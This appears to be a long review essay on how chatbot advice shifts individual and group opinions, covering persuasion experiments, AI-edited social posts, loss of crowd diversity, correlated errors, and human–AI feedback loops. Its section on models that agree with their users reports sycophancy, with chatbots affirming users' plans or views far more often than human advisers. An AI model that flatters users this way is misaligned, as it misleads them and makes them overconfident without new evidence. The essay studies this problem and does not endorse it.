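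Persuasion was much weaker when people used a chatbot for their own purposes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a chatbot that argued against its users' views on universal basic income whenever the conversation gave it an opening. After eight weeks, attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one point on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation were 30. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it. Lack of opportunity does not fully explain the small effect, because users whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings had more than twice as many such conversations but were no more persuaded. The paper suggests that a brief mention in a conversation about something else has much less effect than a long discussion full of facts.

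People can also trust an adviser without doing anything differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, participants chatted with ChatGPT-5.5, chatted with another person or received no advice. They rated ChatGPT as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The published statistics imply that ChatGPT's true effect, compared with no advice, could be anything from a decrease of about £10 to an increase of about £1, so a large increase is unlikely, but the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate decrease.

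### Rewriting posts that other people read

A model can also influence people who never consult it, by changing what they read. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a button that improved users' posts, but has since withdrawn the feature. X has a button that explains other people's posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues asked nine models from five families to draft or improve posts on 13 disputed topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy. They told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning.

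The models still changed the opinions expressed in the posts. When Google's Gemma 3 edited Twitter posts to improve them, it shifted the opinions towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Models from different families had broadly similar biases, perhaps because they were trained on overlapping text. The original post is the standard here, so any consistent shift from the writer's opinion is an error, even on a political question.

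Tsirtsis and colleagues then calculated how such a bias might spread through a social network. In their model, people repeatedly update their opinions. Each person gives a weight λ to the opinion they started with and 1 − λ to the opinions in their contacts' posts, which the AI has edited. The AI keeps a share m of each writer's opinion and replaces the rest with its own fixed position. If everyone has the same λ and influence is evenly balanced, the final shift in average opinion equals the bias from a single round of editing multiplied by

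(1 − λ)/[λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

With λ = 0.2 and m = 0.9, the multiplier is about 2.9, so editing that shifts posts by 2 points would eventually shift average opinion by almost 6 points. The effect grows because people who have read slanted posts write their next posts from a slightly changed position, and the AI then slants those too.

In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial bias. That figure depends on people being very easy to influence. In the simple formula, the multiplier is always below (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is the weight people give their starting opinion, so a multiplier of 8.9 would require λ to be about 10% or less. If λ were 50% or more, the final shift would be smaller than the initial bias.

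Software scored the opinions in the posts and the readers were simulated, so none of this measured whether anyone changed their mind. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) defines distortion as a change in how readers perceive the writer and the writer's views. This definition is more useful because an edit that changes a post's score but not readers' impressions would not spread any bias.

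A platform's instructions can also outweigh whatever biases models share. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced X's feature for explaining posts with Grok and tested it on 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. Of Grok's statements about the posts in favour, 35% supported the post's position and 10% opposed it, while most of its statements about the posts against supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. The imbalance was no longer statistically significant when they removed a single instruction from X, to challenge "mainstream narratives". Gemma's edits had pushed posts on abortion the other way, so people on platforms with different instructions may receive opposite biases.

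### What makes people rely more or less

Experts should in principle give models less weight, because their own first estimates are better. Schoenegger and colleagues found that more and less skilled forecasters benefited equally, but they measured skill with only a few quick questions. Alessa and colleagues cite research in which experts accepted models' suggestions with little revision. People also weigh advice by the adviser's apparent expertise and confidence, according to older research summarised in *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026). They may therefore give a model that writes equally fluently about everything as much weight as an expert, even on subjects it handles badly.

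In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people who disagreed with the model at the start moved further, but they also had further to go. Suppose the model argues for a position at 100 on the scale. A person who starts at 30 and moves 15.2 points has given the model's position a weight of 0.22, while a person who starts at 60 and moves 9.4 points has given it 0.24, so a bigger shift does not necessarily mean more deference. The experiments' comparison also does not show the effect of holding a view strongly, because it groups people by which side they were on. In Maier and colleagues' study, the amount that people first planned to donate very strongly predicted their final choice.

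Time pressure plausibly affects how much a model's answer changes a person's judgement, but there is little direct evidence from chatbots. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which models how judges use risk scores in court, proposes that how often a decision-maker follows an algorithm depends on their limited capacity, their trust in the algorithm and their earlier exposure to it. This is an assumption in the paper's mathematical model, not an experimental finding.

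In the writing experiments, the team warned people about the bias before or after they wrote, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, the 2026 study's senior author, told Scientific American. Yet *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a warning can work. When ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, it was less persuasive if researchers had first told them that its training data favoured sources from the opposing political party. One explanation is that this warning gave people a reason to distrust ChatGPT, and they knew it was arguing with them, whereas a person accepting help with a sentence may not notice any argument to resist. The drawback of this warning was that it made people less willing to accept a correction.

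Seeing models disagree should make people more cautious, but these experiments did not test this. Shared errors would also make disagreement a poor guide to accuracy. If two models each have a typical error of σ and their errors have correlation ρ, their answers typically differ by σ√[2(1 − ρ)]. With σ = 10, the answers differ by about 14 points if the errors are independent, but by only about 6 if ρ = 0.8. A user could take the closer agreement as a sign that the answers are more accurate, although each model's typical error is still 10 points.

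Making a judgement before asking a model gives people something to compare with its answer, and it may help them keep using information that the model lacks. The standard experiment for measuring how much weight people put on advice requires this first judgement, but ordinary users often ask before forming one. If judging first makes people defer less, the experiment understates how much they rely on models in daily life. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign people to judge first or ask first.

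### Why persuasion is weak evidence about unintended bias

Most of the large effects come from models that researchers told to persuade or set up to favour one side. A model with an unintended bias has not been told to persuade anyone. It might estimate a probability as 60% when 50% would be better, or leave out one consideration, and the user might spend ten seconds reading the answer. Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4-point effect came from several minutes of concentrated argument, so it would be wrong to expect a similar effect from a merely slanted answer.

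Other differences could make an unintended bias more influential. The chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* had to work its subject into conversations because few users raised it. A user who asks for a forecast has already raised the subject and wants an answer, so any bias in the forecast reaches them while they are deciding what to think. The bias is also harder to detect because it has no obvious motive behind it.

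For a group, the direction of individual shifts in judgement matters more than their size. Hackenburg and colleagues used a politically balanced set of issues, and rival campaigns with persuasive chatbots would push people in opposite directions. A shared bias pushes everyone the same way, so one-point shifts from millions of ordinary answers could move a population's average more than ten-point shifts from campaigns that cancel each other out.

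*DeliberationBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring ordinary influence. Participants discussed 12 topics with six models, and their views changed in much the same way as in deliberative polls, where members of the public study balanced information and discuss it with one another. The study found no significant overall difference between the six models' effects on any topic, so switching providers would probably not have changed the direction of influence much. But if models change people's views in the same way that informed discussion would, the most likely cause is good information, and the change would not count as propagation.

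### Models that agree with their users

So far the model has given everyone the same answer, but many chatbots adapt their answers to what the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five early chatbots 333 opinionated statements, and the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a newer study in which chatbots validated users' views almost 50% more than human judges did. Maier and colleagues object that the human responses in that comparison came mostly from Reddit, where people like to argue. In their own experiment, which gave human and AI advisers similar instructions, ChatGPT affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations and human advisers in 47%.

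Flattery works against convergence because it moves a model's answer towards the user's existing view. Suppose a model's own estimate is M, and a user tells it that theirs is x. A flattering model answers (1 − s)M + sx, where s measures the flattery. If the user gives this answer a weight of w, their final estimate is x + w(1 − s)(M − x). The table shows the results for two people when M is 60% and w is 0.4.

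| Flattery (s) | Person who starts at 30% | Person who starts at 70% | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: the model gives its own estimate | 42% | 66% | 24 points |
| 0.5: halfway to the user's | 36% | 68% | 32 points |
| 1: the model repeats the user's | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| 1.5: the model exaggerates the user's | 24% | 72% | 48 points |

The two people started 40 points apart. Mild flattery brings them closer together, but less than an honest answer would. If the model agrees completely with each person, the gap stays at 40 points, and it widens only if the model exaggerates each person's view.

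In an experiment by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT chose to donate the full £97 in all 20 attempts when asked directly how much of it to donate. When it advised users in conversation, it recommended £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. People who received no advice donated an average of £30.40. If users would otherwise have chosen that amount, ChatGPT's advice was about 90% of the way from its own answer to theirs. Questioning the model in isolation would therefore have revealed a strong bias towards generosity that mostly did not reach users.

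People change their opinions more often when a chatbot disagrees with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a study of 83 people, 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 33% for one that always supported them and 31% for a balanced one. With so few participants, only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant.

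Flattery can be harmful even when it leaves opinions unchanged. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review, argues that people mistake a reflection of their own view for independent confirmation and become more certain without any new evidence. It cites mathematical models in which even mild flattery makes a perfectly rational user overconfident, including when the user knows that the chatbot may be flattering them. This effect may not show up in the weight on advice, because the person's estimate may not change.

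Flattery also depends on the model having some indication of what the user thinks. Someone who asks whether their plan to vote against a tax is sensible has revealed a view, and the model may encourage them while also encouraging people who plan to vote for it. But if people with no estimate of their own ask how likely a recession is, and phrase the question the same way, they will all get something close to the model's default answer. Flattery is therefore most likely to prevent convergence on politics and personal decisions, and much less likely to prevent it on unfamiliar facts and forecasts, where people have the least reason to doubt the answer.

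## When better individual answers make the group worse

A person who gives an accurate model's answer a lot of weight usually ends up with a better estimate. If everyone in a group does the same, the group's average can get worse, because their errors become more alike and cancel out less. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how both can happen at once. It does not estimate the effect of chatbots on any real group.

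Suppose that N people estimate the same quantity, and that their errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ². They all consult one model, get the same answer and move a share w of the way towards it. The model's squared error averages M over many questions, and its errors are unrelated to the people's. Each person's new error is w times the model's error plus (1 − w) times their own, so the expected squared errors are:

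- one person: w²M + (1 − w)²σ²
- the group's average: w²M + (1 − w)²σ²/N

The model's contribution, w²M, is the same for one person and for the group because everybody shares it. The best weight for one person is σ²/(σ² + M). For the group, σ²/N replaces σ², so the best weight is (σ²/N)/(σ²/N + M).

Take 100 people with a typical error of 20 and a model with a typical error of 10, so that σ² = 400 and M = 100. Each person does best by giving the model a weight of 0.8, which cuts their typical error from 20 to about 8.9. But the typical error of the group's average rises from 2 to about 8. The group's average is most accurate at a weight of about 0.04, and at any weight above about 0.08 it is less accurate than if nobody had used the model. Each person is right to think that the model is twice as accurate as they are, but the group's average was already five times as accurate as the model.

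The diversity prediction theorem explains the gap. It states that a group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. In the example, the group's squared error rises by 60 and the variance falls by 380, so the members' average squared error falls by 320. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) applied the theorem to 2,236 trials from six earlier papers in which people saw or discussed one another's estimates. Estimates became more alike in 90% of the trials, and individuals usually became more accurate even when their group did not.

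*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors, not just spread among the estimates. The theorem does not mean that groups should seek disagreement for its own sake, since random guesses would increase the variance but make everyone's estimates less accurate.

Experiments with AI advice give some support to the calculation. *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) found that AI advice made people's choices more accurate but also more alike, and that people contributed less of the knowledge they had and the AI lacked. In simulations based on those results, groups with AI advice did far worse than groups without it. This work predates ChatGPT, and it did not observe real groups directly. Schoenegger and colleagues had also expected their AI assistants to harm group forecasts, but only the overconfident one did, and only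 when they excluded the Bitcoin question.

### Crowds that already share errors

The strongest reply is that people's errors were never independent. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make this argument about hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Different managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents, so a firm that relies on its own staff may still repeat its competitors' mistakes.

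In the same example, if the 100 people's errors correlate at 0.3, their average has a typical error of about 11.1, slightly worse than the model's. If each person then gives the model's answer a weight of 0.8, the average's typical error falls to about 8.3, so the weight that is best for each person also helps the group.

This benefit depends on the model making different mistakes from the people. A model that learned from human writing may have inherited the errors people share. If its error has a correlation of 0.9 with the people's shared error, the group's typical error falls only to about 10.0. Members would still seem to agree much more, because their estimates' typical distance from the group's average would fall from about 17 to about 3.

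Spiro found some sign of such an overlap. Before ChatGPT, the Metaculus community's pattern of over- and underestimation across subject areas correlated at 0.87 with the models', though the comparison covered only five subject areas.

The table gives typical errors for different weights. The column for one person assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the person's.

| Weight on the model | One person | Group with independent errors | Group with errors correlated at 0.3 | Same group, if the model largely shares its errors |
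|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.25 | 15.2 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At a weight of 0.25, close to what the persuasion experiments implied, even the independent group loses less than one point while its members gain almost five.

Whether a group gains or loses depends on its effective number of forecasters. If everyone uses the weight that is best for them, and the model's errors are unrelated to theirs, the group gains only if its effective number is below

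2 + σ²/M

The ratio σ²/M is the number of independent people whose average would be as accurate as the model. It is 4 in the example, so the threshold is 6. If their errors are correlated at 0.3, the 100 people are equivalent to 3.3 independent people, and using the model improves their average. At a correlation of 0.1 they are equivalent to 9.2, and using the model raises the typical error of their average from 6.6 to 8.1. The model could therefore help or harm a group within Spiro's usual range for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3. It would help a committee of five people with fully independent errors but harm a committee of seven.

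### Better models and more users

A more accurate model raises this threshold. In the next table, each person always uses the weight that is best for them.

| Model's typical error | Best weight for one person | One person's error | Independent group (2.0 without the model) | Correlated group (11.1 without the model) | Group gains if its effective number is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 14.1 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 3 |
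| 10 | 0.80 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 102 |

The most harmful model in the table is only as accurate as its users. Each user still has reason to give it half the weight, because combining two equally accurate estimates is better than using one, but the group's average becomes less accurate in both columns. As models improve, people give them more weight, and the group's error approaches the model's. A crowd whose effective number is ten, the top of Spiro's human range, does better with the model than without it once the model's typical error is less than about 35% of a person's.

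Relying on a model cannot make a group's average worse if the model is at least as accurate as the average would be without it and everyone gives the model the same weight. This is true no matter how closely the model's errors match the people's. Spiro's three models were less accurate than the Metaculus crowd, but the best bots of summer 2026 were roughly as accurate as a team of professionals. Relying on the best systems may therefore no longer make a group's average worse on short-range questions like those in the Metaculus tournaments.

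The number of people who use the model matters, as well as the weight they give it. Suppose some of the 100 people ignore the model and the rest give it a weight of 0.8. If people's own errors are independent, the group does worse than it would without the model once more than six people use it. If their errors are correlated at 0.3, the group's typical error falls from 11.1 when nobody uses the model to 7.8 when half do. It is lowest, at about 7.4, when roughly 70% use it, and rises to 8.3 when everybody does. The group benefits when some members ignore the model, but each of those members has a typical error of 20 instead of the 8.9 they would have if they used it.

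Hedden and Raghavan argue that markets can reward such people. A firm that looks for information its competitors lack can hire good candidates whom the shared algorithm has overlooked. They cite a result showing that when firms in a hiring market choose freely between shared and independent tools, the outcome is always worth at least half as much as the best possible one. That guarantee does not apply to a committee or an opinion poll, where members gain nothing from being independent. In the first example, free choice raised the group's squared error sixteenfold. Prediction markets are more like hiring, because a trader who spots a shared error can profit by betting against it.

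People could also use different models. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) argues that decision aids make individuals more accurate but may make their predictions less diverse, and its title suggests that a crowd can benefit if its members choose different aids. If the independent group split equally among five models, each with a typical error of 10, its average would be off by about 3.6 if the models' errors were independent and 6.2 if they correlated at 0.5. Both errors are smaller than 8.0, and no individual becomes less accurate, but both are larger than the group's error of 2.0 without models.

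A single tool can avoid the loss if it first collects everybody's independent judgement. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of 1,000 job candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' separate assessments chose better candidates than the firms did by acting separately. An ordinary shared algorithm did worst. However, someone still has to produce the separate assessments, which may be expensive. In the example, a tool that reported the average of the 100 independent estimates would give every person a typical error of 2, but only if people made their estimates before seeing its answer.

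### Averages and votes

The trade-off is easiest to see on forecasting platforms and panels that average their members' estimates. Votes have a sharper threshold, because a small shift can reverse the result. Suppose that a very large number of voters are each right 60% of the time, independently, so the majority is almost always right. Suppose also that a model is right 80% of the time. Once more than one voter in six follows the model, the majority is wrong whenever the model is, or 20% of the time, even though the average voter's accuracy has risen from 60% to just over 63%.

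Conversely, on questions where only 40% of voters would have been right, the same sixth of the electorate turns a wrong majority into a right one whenever the model is correct. If the model is equally accurate on both kinds of question, it improves the vote as long as the majority would otherwise have been right less than 80% of the time. As with averages, whether the model helps depends on how its accuracy compares with the group's.

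*Right, No Matter Why* (2023) describes an experiment in which an AI was set up to give wrong advice on five of ten health-related statements. When the wrong advice came with a plausible explanation, the majority answer became wrong on all three statements where it had been right. When the AI only labelled statements true or false, the majority answer never reversed. Three statements is a very small sample, and current models are much more accurate than an adviser that is wrong half the time. But the result shows that wrong advice can mislead a majority, not just a few impressionable people.

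According to *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making* (2022), the harm from wrong advice grows relative to the benefit of correct advice as a crowd gets larger. The paper proposes withholding more advice from larger crowds, and adjusting advice this way made the crowd more accurate in an experiment where people classified images. A chatbot cannot easily do this because it cannot detect how many other members of a jury or committee have asked it the same question.

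### Decisions that people make alone

Many decisions don't involve averaging people's estimates. If 100 patients each use a model to estimate the risk of their own treatment, the error that matters is each patient's own. The fall from 20 to 8.9 is then a real gain, and the loss of diversity does not directly harm them. Most everyday uses of chatbots are like this, and a measure of group accuracy would not show the benefit.

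Even so, a person deciding alone can do better by keeping their judgement separate from the model's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgements, across more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. In the first, people saw the AI's advice before deciding. In the second, a person and the AI judged the case separately, and another person who had not seen the AI's answer settled any disagreement. The second method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. It needed the extra person in 22% to 49% of cases, so some of the gain must come from additional human effort.

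Advised people mostly kept their first answer. When they had disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, they switched only 34% of the time, whereas the independent second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, gave the same answer as the AI in 71% of such cases. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person gave the AI's answer about half the time. People and AI systems evidently find some of the same cases misleading, and keeping their judgements separate does not correct those errors.

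Shared errors also affect someone who decides alone after asking for several opinions. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether its members are all right or all wrong. If five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their unanimous answer is right 98.6% of the time. If all five are repeating one source, it is right only 70% of the time.

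Too little disagreement can therefore be a warning sign. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers were each right 90% of the time, at least two would dissent in about 61% of cases, although the majority would almost never be wrong. If a panel's members disagree much less often than that, they may be making the same errors, or the questions may be easy.

### When failing together is the harm

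Sometimes the damage depends on how many people are wrong at once. Finance is the usual example. Spiro notes that institutions with the same risk models can seem to hold diversified positions until they all fail together, but offers this as a parallel, not as evidence about language models.

Suppose that ten banks each use their own method to spot a dangerous type of loan, and each method misses it 10% of the time, independently. A crisis happens only if at least five banks miss it at once, which happens about 0.16% of the time. If they all switch to a single model that misses it 2% of the time, each bank becomes five times less likely to miss it. But all ten banks now miss it together, so a crisis is about 12 times as likely. The shared model would have to miss it less than 0.16% of the time to make the system safer. If the banks' own methods already tended to fail together, as real ones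 may, the increase in risk would be smaller.

Improving a model can reduce its average error without reducing the errors that all its users share. A hypothetical model is wrong on 12% of questions. On 2% it always makes the same mistake, and on the other 10% its mistakes vary from user to user. If a new version removes all the varying mistakes, its error rate falls to 2%, but it still gives everybody the same wrong answer on that 2% of questions. If more people then rely on the model because it has improved, the shared errors will reach more people.

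Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) found a similar pattern in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, where language models read the record of a card game and inferred how each player interpreted hints. When the record held evidence about a player, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11%. The chance that three copies of the same model were all wrong about a player fell much less, from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. When one copy misread a player, the other three made the same mistake 41% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 78% for Claude Opus 5.5.

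Teams of different Claude models still failed together 7.5% of the time, so mixing these versions helped only a little. The study also found a milder form of the pattern among people. In data from the Good Judgment Project, three forecasters drawn from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with 0.15% if their errors had been independent. For both people and models, some of this overlap occurs because certain questions are hard for everyone.

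Shared errors can be useful. Beaumaster and Schrater give the example of two judgements that are each right 80% of the time. If a plan fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. If either error alone makes the plan fail, the failure rate is 36% with independent errors but still 20% with fully shared ones. A backup therefore adds no protection if it shares all the first system's errors, but two teams that must both be right may do better with the same information.

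Identical decisions also don't always harm more people. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared hiring algorithm changes which applicants are left without work but not how many. Loans are different because their number isn't fixed. Cohen and colleagues note that if lenders' models share a gap in their training data, every lender could reject the same qualified person.

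### What the calculation leaves out

The one-step model assumes that everyone gets the same answer, but real users word their questions differently and may receive flattering replies. If 30 of the 100 units of squared error in M varied independently between users, the independent group's typical error would rise to 6.7 instead of 8.0. The model also assumes that everyone gives the chatbot's answer the same weight. In practice, people may consult a chatbot mainly when they are unsure, and those who know the subject may rely on it less, which would preserve some of the group's best information.

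The calculation treats advice as a single number. But a chatbot can also supply facts and arguments that people combine with what they already know, which could make groups as well as individuals more accurate. The calculation also leaves out how much harm a mistake does, how much time a model saves, and whether later events correct people's errors.

Finally, it stops after people have taken the advice once. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a longer process in which the AI keeps learning from the beliefs of people it has already influenced, so both the model's errors and the people's change over time.

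## What happens when models and people keep learning from each other

After people take a model's advice, their changed opinions can end up in the text and ratings that developers use to train the next model. This feedback loop can amplify an error that would have done limited damage if it had occurred only once, or make it persist despite evidence against it. Experiments have tested parts of the loop, but most of the work on whole populations is mathematical, so its conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions.

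### One trip round the loop

The face-judging experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* was the last in a series of steps. Glickman and Sharot first showed 50 people sets of faces for half a second each, without AI advice. Exactly half the sets were more sad than happy, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

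Another 50 people did the task alone and then alongside the program. They answered each question before seeing the program's answer, so any change shows what they had learned from earlier trials. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time alone, 50.7% over the first 50 trials with the program, and 61.4% over the last 50.

The bias did not grow when people replaced the program. People who had studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, and participants who then saw those people's answers showed no significant change. Part of the program's influence came from its label. When the researchers told participants that the program was another person, participants chose "more sad" only 55.3% of the time in the last 50 trials.

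The program amplified the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training it on two artificial sets of answers, each with 53% "more sad". The program reproduced the three-point bias when the answers were otherwise accurate, but when they were otherwise random it answered "more sad" every time, which is the best guess if the faces don't help predict the answer. In the random case, a program that reported probabilities could have given 53% each time without amplifying the bias. Having to pick one answer makes the bias grow, much as preference optimization makes a chatbot give its most common answer more often.

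Accuracy spreads in the same way as bias. In another task, people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. During 30 trials with a program that overestimated by 25 points on average, people's estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high, so they took on about 8% of its bias. During 30 trials with an accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. They believed the accurate program had influenced them more, although the measured influence was the same for both programs.

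Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people of different races and sexes was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns did not shift towards white men.

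None of these experiments tested the full feedback loop, because nobody retrained a program on the answers of people it had influenced. They also did not test how long the bias lasts. People working alone tended to lose their bias. In the first group, it fell from 6.7 points in the first quarter of the trials to 1.9 points in the rest.

### Training on influenced opinions

A bias can build up when new models learn from people whose opinions earlier models have influenced. Suppose that a model learns people's average estimate and adds 10 points, and that people then move a quarter of the way towards its answer. If people start out right, the first version leaves them 2.5 points too high. The developer trains the second version on their new opinions, so its answer is 12.5 points too high and moves people's error up to 5 points. Each new version adds another 2.5 points to people's error.

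Outside evidence limits how large the error grows. If it removes 10% of people's error between model versions, the error levels off at 22.5 points. If it removes half, the error levels off at 2.5 points, the same as after one uncorrected round. These numbers are invented, but they show that a loop is most dangerous on questions where people rarely get outside evidence.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues compare this kind of loop to model collapse, in which models get worse because they train on text that models wrote. Opinions influenced by chatbots are harder to filter out than machine-written text, because people write them. Even if a developer deleted all machine-written text from the training data, a model could still learn from people who had taken their views from a chatbot. The loop can also run faster than retraining, since a chatbot that searches the web can find such views within days.

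### A model that averages people's beliefs

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, each person starts with one private estimate, equal to the truth plus independent noise. All the estimates are equally reliable and no evidence arrives later, so the best possible answer is the plain average of the starting estimates.

Without a model, each person repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to, possibly including their own. Economists call this DeGroot learning. If everyone is connected, at least indirectly, they all end up with the same belief. This consensus is also an average of the starting estimates, but people with more listeners have more influence on it. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues then add an AI system, and three things happen at each step:

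1. The system calculates a weighted average of people's current beliefs, m(t). The training weights, α, show how much each person's beliefs count. People who write more online might have larger weights.
2. The system's answer, a(t), moves part of the way towards that average: a(t+1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)m(t). Here ρ stands for persistence, not correlation. If it is close to 1, the system changes slowly. If it is close to 0, the system follows current beliefs closely.
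3. Each person gives the system's answer a weight of β and the people they listen to a weight of 1 − β.

Without the system, two people who trust themselves and each other equally would each have 50% of the influence on the consensus. In this example, the system is trained only on the first person, and β and ρ are both 0.5. If the first person starts at 100 and the second at 0, the final consensus equals the first person's influence as a percentage.

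| Step | System's answer | People's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 100 and 0 |
| 1 | 100 | both 50 |
| 2 | 75 | both 75 |
| 3 | 75 | both 75 |

In step 1, the system repeats the first person's starting estimate of 100, while the two people average theirs and get 50. In step 2, the system and the people move halfway towards each other, so they all reach 75 and stay there. This raises the first person's influence from 50% to 75%.

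A 75:25 average of two equally reliable estimates is only as accurate as an equal average of 1.6 independent estimates, instead of two. This happens even though the system has no bias of its own and nobody has misreported anything. Training the system equally on both people would have left the consensus at 50.

This small case shows how a model can redistribute influence, and slower updating gives the first person more of it. The first person's influence would be 92% with a persistence of 0.9 and 68% with a persistence of 0.1, because a slow system keeps its lopsided first sample for longer. The case therefore does not show that fast updating is dangerous.

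The paper's main theorem concerns a majority and a minority who listen mostly to their own group. This segregation gives the majority more influence than its share of the population. For example, a majority twice as large as the minority makes up 67% of the population, but if people are ten times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group, the paper's equations give the majority 78% of the influence, even without an AI system.

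Well-chosen training weights could correct this imbalance, but a developer does not know exactly how segregated the population is or how much each group relies on the system. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues therefore look for weights that improve the consensus across a range of possible populations. They prove that a range of such weights exists if the system updates slowly enough, but that there are practically none once it updates faster than a certain threshold. A fast system keeps learning beliefs that segregation has already distorted and feeding them back to people. The size of this effect varies too much between populations for one set of weights to suit them all.

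Under the theorem, some weights may still help a particular population even when the system is fast. The proof assumes that the range of possible populations includes very segregated ones. At the top of the range in the example above, links within groups would have to be more than 40 times as likely as links between groups. According to the paper, the result may hold under weaker conditions.

When both groups rely on the system equally, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always makes the consensus worse in the paper's example, and the error grows with segregation. If that reliance is light, favouring the minority helps at moderate levels of segregation, but it overcorrects when the groups mix freely and also does harm when they hardly mix.

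Local systems do better than a global one in the part of the paper that models two topics, where each group has first-hand information about only one of them. Each topic has its own system, which learns only from the informed group, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Compared with having no system, these two systems always improve the consensus on both topics. Replacing them with a single global system makes the consensus worse on at least one. However, the comparison with having no system favours the local systems. Real people can say that they don't know, but in the model, people who know nothing about a topic start with an estimate of zero, and others average that in as if it were evidence.

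### When the same evidence counts twice

Nobody in these examples receives any evidence after the start. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) shows that a group can get stuck on a wrong answer even while evidence keeps arriving. The group consists of one AI system and N − 1 people who do not talk to one another. At every step, each person takes a new, imperfect measurement of some unknown quantity. A belief consists of an estimate and a level of confidence. When someone combines beliefs, the more confident ones count for more, and the confidence of the result is the sum of theirs.

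Adding confidence levels is correct if each belief rests on separate evidence, but here the evidence overlaps. The AI system learns from people's overall opinions, which already include what it told them earlier, and people then treat its next answer as independent confirmation. Both the system and the people can therefore count the same measurement many times.

The system gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the system's a weight of λ₂. If every person adds one unit of confidence, the system gains (N − 1)λ₁ units, and each person gets back

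(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this product is below 1, the echoes fade, and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the true value. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially, while new evidence builds up only at a steady rate. Early measurements then outweigh all later evidence, and the group becomes more and more confident in a wrong value.

With N = 101, there are 100 people, and the product reaches 1 when both weights are 0.1. If both are 0.12, each trip round the loop multiplies the old evidence by 1.44, so after ten trips it counts about 38 times as much. If both are 0.08, each trip multiplies it by 0.64, and after ten trips only about 1% is left. A small difference in trust therefore determines whether the group keeps learning.

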